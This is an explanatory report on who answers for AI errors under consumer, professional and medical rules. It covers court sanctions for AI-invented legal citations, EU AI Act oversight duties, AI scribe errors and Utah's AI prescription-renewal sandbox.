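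Warnings can still protect a provider, as *Walters v. OpenAI* showed in 2025. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about inaccurate output and did not believe the claim. Walters had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, but its warnings to the journalist weakened his case. They worked because the journalist was sceptical and checked. If an agent published the same claim or acted on it, there might be no sceptical reader to check it first.

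Suppliers can also face claims from people affected by their customers' use of a product. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in 2024 let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company whose software screened applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. This early ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

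The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has taken a position close to the tribunal's in *Moffatt*. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers.

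The CMA also expects the business to look for the errors. In its example of an agent that handles refunds, someone with suitable experience should regularly review the exchanges and check that the decisions reflect each customer's request and the correct time limits. If the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns policy, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflow. The CMA asks for "a human in the loop", but a regular review may happen after the agent has refused a refund. The business is therefore a supervisor that can correct a refusal later, and the customer has no duty to check.

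Another of the CMA's examples is a service whose agent finds and recommends the cheapest deals for its customers. The company running it has to make sure the results are accurate and match what the customer asked for. An AI company that sells a shopping agent directly to consumers is in much the same position, so telling users in its terms to check everything would not excuse it from its duties under consumer law. But the guidance is the regulator's view of the law, and a court could disagree.

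### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

Two articles of the EU's AI Act directly address whether people can do the checking they are assigned. They apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness. An agent that pays a firm's invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in suitable measures or identify those that the deployer should put in place. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it themselves. For systems that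 identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images, at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

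A bank that gave a junior employee 400 credit recommendations a day to review, and no power to reject them, would have trouble meeting Article 26. If the software did not show why it gave each applicant a particular score, the provider might also have failed under Article 14. Dividing the work between the bank and the provider in this way is more realistic than a contract that simply tells the user to check. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and an organisation could appoint a trained person with full authority who still misses most of them.

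These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act is enforced mainly by public authorities and does not itself compensate anyone. A breach could still help an injured person under the Product Liability Directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

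### What regulators said about agents in 2026

American and British regulators took different approaches. In July the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. According to the FTC's announcement, companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. The draft concerns deliberate changes. Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that technical errors and hallucinations would not automatically break the law. An agent that accidentally paid a bill twice would therefore not be the draft's main concern.

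The FTC also takes action against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. Forkast, a news site, cites a $930,000 settlement in May 2026 over a fictitious "Active Listening" tool. It also reports that the Congressional Research Service found in July that no federal guidance specifically addressed agents. A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, would make the FTC the main authority for consumer agents, but Congress has not enacted it. Federal enforcement can therefore punish a company for false claims about its agent's capability without settling who must catch the agent's errors when the company described it truthfully.

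In Britain the CMA works with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper the forum published in March. According to that summary, businesses should set clear thresholds for when an agent must defer to a person, and human involvement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must be more than rubber-stamping. The thresholds matter for decision on request, where the person can act only if the agent asks.

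In the autumn, the four regulators turned to personal agents, which act for consumers. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), dated 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to these agents. A letter to ministers followed on 16 November. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that a director at the data protection regulator had already said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

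The CMA came closest to addressing the building firm's problem in its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). The paper describes a hypothetical consumer whose agent manages shopping and household finances, and lists switching to an unsuitable supplier as a risk. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation before high-risk actions and "clear accountability including liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". The paper does not specify who should bear that liability. It also does not cover the duplicate invoice, where the agent acts within its instructions but still gets the payment wrong.

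## What must a lawyer who uses AI check, and what happens when the check fails?

The rule on who is responsible for an AI's mistakes is firmer for lawyers than for consumers, and it is older than AI. A lawyer who signs a court document, or supervises the person drafting it, is responsible for its contents, whatever tools were used. The lawyer can buy software or ask a colleague to check the draft, but that doesn't transfer the responsibility to the vendor or the colleague.

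### What a signature certifies

*Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, made the problem famous. A passenger was suing an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it because Schwartz could not appear in that court. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, the lawyers first stood by the decisions and sent the court copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The penalties applied to LoDuca even though he had signed the reply without doing the ChatGPT research.

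That mattered because of Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The usual test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good faith is no defence for a lawyer who made no inquiry. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

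State disciplinary authorities enforce a second set of duties, and can take away a lawyer's licence. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 3.3 forbids false statements of law to a court and requires lawyers to correct any they have made. Rule 5.1 requires managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers follow the rules, and Rule 5.3 requires the same for non-lawyers. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from non-lawyer "assistants" to "assistance", to make clear that the rule covers outside services as well as staff.

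### How much checking the ABA expects

The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024. It said that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when using a product made for legal work, or when only looking for ideas. In the committee's most concrete example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer need not necessarily read every contract if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

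A lawyer who follows that example accepts that some errors will get through. Suppose the lawyer checks 100 summaries, finds no errors and relies on the tool for 2,000 more. At 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean some 60 faulty summaries among the 2,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the contracts are for.

The committee is stricter about court documents. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis as well as its citations, correct misstatements of law or fact, add missing authorities that bind the court, and fix misleading arguments. The Texas ethics committee's Opinion 705, of February 2025, is stricter still as worded, and says lawyers should "always verify the accuracy of any responses" from a generative AI tool. The first committee's approach is flexible, much like OpenAI's terms, while the Texas rule is uniform, like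 Anthropic's.

Both opinions concern tools that produce material for a lawyer to use, not agents that file documents or email the other side by themselves. Recent court rules also focus on citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had considered an AI rule and concluded that its existing rules were sufficient.

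Those existing rules apply to agents to some extent. In federal court, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed if the lawyer authorised it and the lawyer's name is in the signature block. If an agent with access to the account filed a brief overnight, the lawyer could dispute having authorised that particular brief, but could hardly claim to have inquired into it first. Of the four classes, Rule 11 requires review before effect, so a lawyer who supervises the agent by reading its log the next morning is too late.

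### Five signatures on one brief

The duty to check extends beyond the person who used the AI. In February 2026, Judge Julie Robinson of the federal court in Kansas disciplined five lawyers for two briefs in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent dispute about changing the look of a cursor on a website. Only one of the five, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT.

Their client's technical expert had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his evidence. Seth, who had practised for more than thirty years, was dealing with the final illnesses of his mother and aunt. He asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with supporting case law. He put the results into the brief without checking them.

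Judge Robinson listed eleven faulty items. One decision, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal. Most of the others were real decisions with invented quotations, or decisions that did not support the point. In one of them, the appeals court had actually upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on a wrong reading of the patent. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table with their reply. The judge learned of the problem only months later, when she reached the motion to correct the brief.

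| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Sanction, besides a public admonishment |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Wrote the faulty passages with ChatGPT | $5,000, removal from the case, a report to his state regulators and new checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Signed without reading | $3,000 and new procedures for his firm |
| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Signed without reading | $3,000 |
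| David Cooper, local counsel | Read and filed the briefs but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, associate | Drafted other passages and made small edits | None |

Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI. But the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Joe did not say how the firm enforced it. Judge Robinson held that each signer's duty was "nondelegable", and observed that lawyers who had not read the briefs could have left their names off.

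Cooper read both briefs in full on the day they were due, and no citation looked wrong to him. He had noticed and fixed an incomplete citation in an earlier filing, but the citations ChatGPT invented were complete, so a reader could tell they were fake only by looking each one up.

The judge did avoid making the most junior person bear the liability. She found that Doell's superiors had put him in "an untenable position", because nobody expected him to review a far more senior lawyer's research. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania took a similar view of a senior New York lawyer who had fired a new colleague over an AI-written memorandum full of false citations. It sanctioned her and her local co-counsel, neither of whom had read the cases, and noted that she had not explained why she didn't treat the mistake as a lesson.

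One reasonable objection to making every signer check is that the client may pay five times for five lawyers to look up the same citations, and the fifth check will rarely find anything. Judge Robinson's answer is that lawyers can decline to sign, which would leave one or two people clearly in charge of checking. She also quotes an earlier decision that "blind reliance" on another lawyer *can* break the rule. That wording seems to let a lawyer rely on a colleague after asking what they checked.

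Some other federal courts would not have gone as far. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires a finding of bad faith when a judge raises Rule 11 without a request from the other side and the lawyer can no longer withdraw the document. Under that test, Cooper would probably not have been fined. The client, Lexos, had not known about ChatGPT but still lost out, because its brief had only three supporting cases left after the judge struck out the bad citations.

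### What the English courts ask of a firm's leaders

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which two High Court judges dealt with two unrelated cases on 6 June 2025. Frederick Ayinde was challenging a London council over housing, and his barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI to find them. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming about £89 million from a bank, and 18 of the 45 authorities in his side's documents did not exist.

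Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* explains that Al-Haroun did the research himself, using publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and online sources, and that his solicitor relied on his citations without checking them. The solicitor was still held responsible for the research, although the client had in effect done the lawyer's job.

The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free collection of judgments, before using it. According to Edge (2025), a barrister at the chambers 11KBW, the duty also falls on lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The judges called this "no different" from relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. Solicitors were already accountable for the work under Rule 3.5 of their regulator's conduct code, and Solicitors Journal's *Can artificial intelligence be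 trusted for legal research?* calls this the most important of their existing duties.

Comparing a chatbot to a trainee is a better guide to who is responsible for the work than to how to check it. A supervisor learns over months which tasks a trainee does badly, and a trainee who is unsure can say so. A chatbot may present an invented case in exactly the same form as a real one, so a lawyer who checks only the parts that look weak, as a supervisor might with a trainee, will miss it.

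The court brought no contempt proceedings, but it referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. The referral of the solicitor in Ayinde's case covered what he had done to check the barrister's competence and experience, and how he responded when the other side raised the problem.

The judges also said that heads of chambers and managing partners throughout the profession must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone providing legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that courts will in future ask whether those leaders have done so. A managing partner could therefore have to explain a failure in a document that somebody else wrote, checked and signed. The judgment lets each firm choose its measures, but a memo announcing a ban would probably not be enough, because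 the judges thought that guidance alone had not worked.

Failures have continued, and by 28 October 2026 a tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee listed 100 confirmed and suspected British cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Days later the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, whose judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to an extract in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. A person can therefore use AI without opening a chatbot, or perhaps without noticing. A firm would catch such a precedent by having staff look up every authority, but might miss it if it only told them to verify "AI output".

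### What the record of failures contains

Charlotin's database is the fullest record of these errors. It held 206 cases when MPR News (2025) reported on it in July 2025, and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Charlotin adds a case when a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or implies, that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, although the database includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

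Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, attributed 885 of the American entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers use AI than in 2023, and judges and opponents now know what to look for, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that sanctions fail to deter lawyers. Nobody counts the AI-assisted documents that cause no trouble, so the database cannot show whether the error rate is rising or falling.

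The court did not identify the tool in most of the lawyers' entries. Among the tools identified, ChatGPT was the most common, but products made for lawyers appeared in some 30 to 40 entries. One lawyer told the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that he had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. In April 2026 that court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A vendor could take on the liability by agreeing to repay a law firm's losses from such an error, but the lawyer would still have to explain the filing to the judge.

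Penalties vary widely. About one in five of the entries for American lawyers records a professional sanction, and others end with a warning. Among entries with a sum of money, the median was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. In June 2026 another judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI. The largest sum was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. In October 2026 a New York judge who had already ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

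Much of the difference in how courts respond comes from what lawyers do after someone finds the error. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon case, in which a firm that had cited two invented cases admitted it at once and took steps that satisfied the court. In *Couvrette*, by contrast, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support, and the judge called this a cover-up. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the brief.

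### Can a lawyer do what the rules require?

A lawyer can check every citation in a brief. For each one, the lawyer must establish whether the decision exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether it supports the point. A brief with 20 citations therefore requires 60 checks, all of which can be made against published judgments if the lawyer has access to them. In *Mata*, the lawyers said they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little federal case law.

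Software can help check whether a case exists, and Charlotin offers an automated reference checker. Checking whether the case supports an argument takes more reading. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a document with invented quotations from real decisions. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions. The judge spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

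Lawyers may need to check facts in the same way. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). The lawyer could have caught the invention by checking the trial transcript, which can be very long but is finite.

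Finding what an AI has left out is much harder. Suppose ChatGPT had given Seth only real decisions, accurately quoted, but had omitted the one that went against his client. All five lawyers could have checked every citation and found nothing wrong. To find the omission, one of them would have had to research the question again without the AI's list, which is the work Seth was trying to avoid. The same applies to an argument that uses sound cases but misses a better one. A lawyer who turned to AI because the field was unfamiliar probably won't notice a weakness that someone who knows the field might see at once.

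The professional rules partly allow for this. Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose binding authority directly against their client that the other side has not mentioned, but only if they *know* of it. The English conduct code likewise covers relevant cases the solicitor is aware of. A lawyer who never finds the adverse decision has therefore not breached the duty of candour, although the research may not have been competent. Opinion 512 goes further by telling lawyers to correct an AI's failure to include controlling authority, but it doesn't explain how a lawyer would know that the search was complete.

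In court, the opposing lawyers provide a second check. They have a strong reason to look for adverse cases that a brief omits, and Overstock's lawyers found the false ones. A contract or a letter of advice has no such reader. If an AI leaves a necessary clause out of a building contract, the client may learn of it only in a dispute years later, and would then have to prove that the lawyer was negligent and that the omission caused the loss. Charlotin's database would probably not include such a failure, since it records the kind of error that is easiest to look up.

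### A law firm that works through AI

One English firm has designed its service to leave its solicitors less of the hard checking. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Philip Young, a solicitor, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded it to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software reads the client's invoice, writes to the debtor and prepares the documents needed in the small claims court up to the trial.

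The SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software takes a step only when the client approves it. It also does not propose case law, which the SRA considered a high-risk area for language models. It therefore cannot invent precedents, and leaving them out carries little risk because small debt claims rarely depend on precedent. The remaining errors are more like those of the invoice agent, such as a wrong sum, a wrong company name or a missed deadline.

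The SRA holds named solicitors accountable for the system's output and for anything that goes wrong, and it requires the firm to carry the same insurance as any other law firm. For a firm set up as a company, the minimum cover is £3 million per claim. If the building firm from the earlier example were English and used Garfield to pursue a customer, the owner would approve each letter and be responsible for supplying the right invoice. But if a software error then led to a suit against the wrong company, the owner would have a claim against an insured law firm. A firm with fewer than ten employees could also complain to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order up to £50,000 in compensation. Both sums are far above the cap that OpenAI's terms would put on the owner's claim.

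For the client, then, Garfield is close to a provider-answerable service, even though the client has to approve each step. But someone at the firm still has to find the errors. Young said at the launch that he was checking everything the system produced, and that the firm would move to checking samples as it grew. The reason is plainly the price, since a first reminder to a debtor cost £2, which would pay for very little of a solicitor's time. Once the firm checks only samples, it will send some letters that no solicitor has read, and the named solicitors will answer for those too.

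## What must a clinician who uses AI check, and who answers for a missed error?

Several bodies separately decide what a doctor must check, whereas a lawyer's duty to check centres on the signature on a court document. A licensing board can discipline a doctor, a state legislature may require clinicians to review what an AI produces, a device regulator decides which software needs its approval, and a court can award compensation. Most of these bodies hold the clinician responsible for acting on an AI's mistake, but few consider whether the clinician could have caught it.

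### What professional bodies expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license American doctors. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. Part of the reason is that the boards have no power over software, so they can discipline only the doctor.

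Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation must be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the recommendation should record the reason, which will usually be that following it would have meant poor care. If nobody can trace how the software reached its answer, the doctor must still offer a reasonable interpretation. That interpretation may be little more than a guess about the software, but the doctor can explain why a treatment suits a particular patient.

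FSMB also wants hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools to give doctors training and reports on how well the tools perform. Medical boards generally can't enforce that part. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025) adopted the part boards can enforce, and says it will continue to hold its licensees responsible for the care they provide with AI.

Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. But the American Medical Association, which represents doctors and doesn't license them, adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses and insure themselves against it. Under the same policy, an employer should be liable if it forces doctors to use a system whose risks they cannot reduce. This benefits doctors, but it also places liability with whoever could have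 prevented the harm.

Doctors may be comfortable keeping the final decision. "The human is still the gold standard," a radiologist told Lee and colleagues, who interviewed only six clinicians.

### State laws that require a clinician

Some American states have gone beyond professional guidance. Since September 2025, a Texas law, SB 1188, has applied to practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment. They must review every record created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI.

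Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may use AI to help process a request for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional can refuse the request as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances.

In 2023, ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna picked out claims whose diagnosis didn't match a list of accepted procedures, and that company doctors signed the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. A law that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed this practice. The second requirement matters because a doctor can't consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds.

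Another Californian law, AB 3030, gives clinics a reason to have someone check AI-generated messages. If a clinic uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health, the message must carry a notice saying so and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. But the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be, so a patient who receives a message without a notice can't tell how closely anyone read it.

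Illinois's law, the strictest of these, took effect in August 2025 and covers only therapy. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make independent therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as keeping notes if they take full responsibility for the output.

### When a doctor's check keeps software outside device law

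In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, a product must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results, a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
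3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how a product can meet the fourth condition. Developers should state what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the doctor which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. In one FDA example, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines behind them, and shows how the patient matches each one's criteria, so the doctor can disagree with a particular step.

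Urgency also affects whether a program is regulated as a device. One that estimates a patient's general risk of a future heart attack or stroke can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. A National Law Review article warns that this could still bring many products under device law, because so much health care is urgent.

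The 2026 guidance also relaxes the rules for software that gives one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated such software as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A single answer is easier to accept without thinking than a list, which gives the doctor something to compare.

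The product's legal status therefore depends partly on the doctor being able to check its advice. If the program meets all four conditions, its maker can sell it without the FDA first examining whether that advice is accurate. The doctor's check replaces the FDA's examination, although many doctors may assume that the FDA has also done one.

The test also depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a program that shows its sources clearly can remain exempt even if most of its users never open them. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must catch. The guidance is not binding, and developers can propose other ways to meet the law's conditions.

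Because radiology software analyses images, it gets no exemption and remains a device even if a radiologist reads every scan. A program that drafts a report from a radiologist's own written findings can benefit from the FDA's lighter approach, but it becomes a device if it also analyses the scan.

### Who signs a note that an AI wrote?

Many doctors now use an "ambient scribe", which records a conversation with a patient and drafts the note. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model then selects parts of it and rewrites them under headings such as symptoms, examination, diagnosis and plan. The doctor edits and signs the draft, which becomes part of the patient's record, where other clinicians may rely on it for years.

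The two stages produce different errors. Speech recognition may transcribe a drug's name wrongly, while the language model may misinterpret a correctly transcribed sentence. Tierney and colleagues (2024) described examples from the Permanente Medical Group in California. When one doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination, the draft recorded it as done. When another talked about problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, the draft recorded a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease.

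In a British study of how often language models make such errors, Asgari and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to compare 450 AI-written notes with their transcripts. Several of the researchers worked for a company that makes an AI scribe. Of nearly 13,000 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something the transcript did not support, or about four sentences per ten notes. The clinicians judged 44% of these errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted relevant information from 3.45% of the transcript sentences, though a smaller share of these omissions was serious. These figures combine 18 versions of the system, and the better versions made far fewer serious errors.

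A doctor who reads the draft straight after the visit will probably notice if it records an examination that never happened. It's harder to notice that the draft leaves out a remark about chest pain that the patient made while leaving. To catch that, the doctor has to remember the remark or check the transcript. A doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of the day has to do this for twenty conversations. Lawyers have the same difficulty noticing a case that an AI leaves out, although the doctor has the advantage of having heard the missing remark.

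FSMB says the doctor still has a duty to review the record and is likely to be accountable if an inaccurate record harms a patient. Poor record-keeping was the basis of 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019, before these tools were common.

In England, the health service's April 2025 guidance says clinicians must review an AI scribe's output before relying on it, and the organisation that introduces the scribe must assess its clinical safety and train staff to use it. The guidance warns that there is little case law on who is liable, and that the organisation may have to pay. It also says that software that summarises a conversation, rather than only transcribing it, is likely to be a medical device, whereas American makers generally treat their scribes as administrative software.

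A lawsuit filed in San Diego in November 2025 involves a simpler check. A patient alleges that Sharp HealthCare used an AI scribe to record his appointment without his permission, and that the visit note falsely said he had consented. If he is right, the clinician who signed the note could have caught the error by reading one sentence. The claim is about privacy, not negligent treatment.

### Whom do jurors blame?

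Professional rules do not determine how a jury would divide the blame. In an American malpractice case, a patient generally must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. Few juries have had to decide what that standard requires of a doctor who uses AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

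In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,334 American adults. Each read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

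| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the problem, but the radiologist did not report it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for ignoring a correct flag. Using an AI that missed the same problem helped the radiologist little, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Participants apparently still expected the radiologist to find what the AI had missed. After a flag, the radiologist has to respond to a possible problem rather than notice it, and participants were less forgiving of a wrong response.

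They were more forgiving when they also learned how often the AI's flags were false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, this information reduced support for the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. The fall in the lung cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear how often the AI's flags were false alarms, and the hospital needs to have recorded this.

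The experiment is limited because participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Still, it suggests that radiologists have an incentive to act on every flag, because ordering an unnecessary scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than dismissing a correct warning. A written reason for dismissing a flag, which FSMB's policy calls for, may help the radiologist in court, but it also proves that the radiologist saw the warning.

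An earlier experiment found that following an AI's advice can sometimes protect a doctor from harsh judgment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI advised a doctor on the dose of a cancer drug and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who didn't. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it gave the doctor no similar advantage.

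Malpractice decisions about modern AI are very rare. Mello and Guha (2024) searched American case law for physical injuries involving software and found 51 relevant cases, most of them about older technology. One of the more useful precedents, *Lowe v. Cerner*, involved no AI. A doctor meant to order continuous monitoring of a patient's oxygen level after surgery, but the order recorded in the hospital's software did not call for it, and the patient suffered brain damage. In 2022 a federal appeals court revived the claim that the software's maker had designed it badly. A doctor's mistake therefore doesn't necessarily protect a company whose design made the mistake likely.

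### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

In Utah, an AI can renew a prescription without a doctor seeing the request first. The state has a "regulatory sandbox", which temporarily waives certain rules so that a company can test a product. Doctronic was the first medical company to join, and its service opened to patients in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a resident chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4.

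The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the signed terms. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The software must pass the request to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines or raises a safety concern, and the patient can ask for a physician at any time.

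Doctronic's physicians check the software's decisions in three phases, which correspond to different classes:

| Phase | Renewals that a physician reviews | When | The physician's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of the first 250 in each group of medicines | Before the pharmacy receives them | Review before effect |
| 2 | All of the next 1,000 | Afterwards | Supervision |
| 3 | 5–10% each month | Afterwards | Supervision of a sample |

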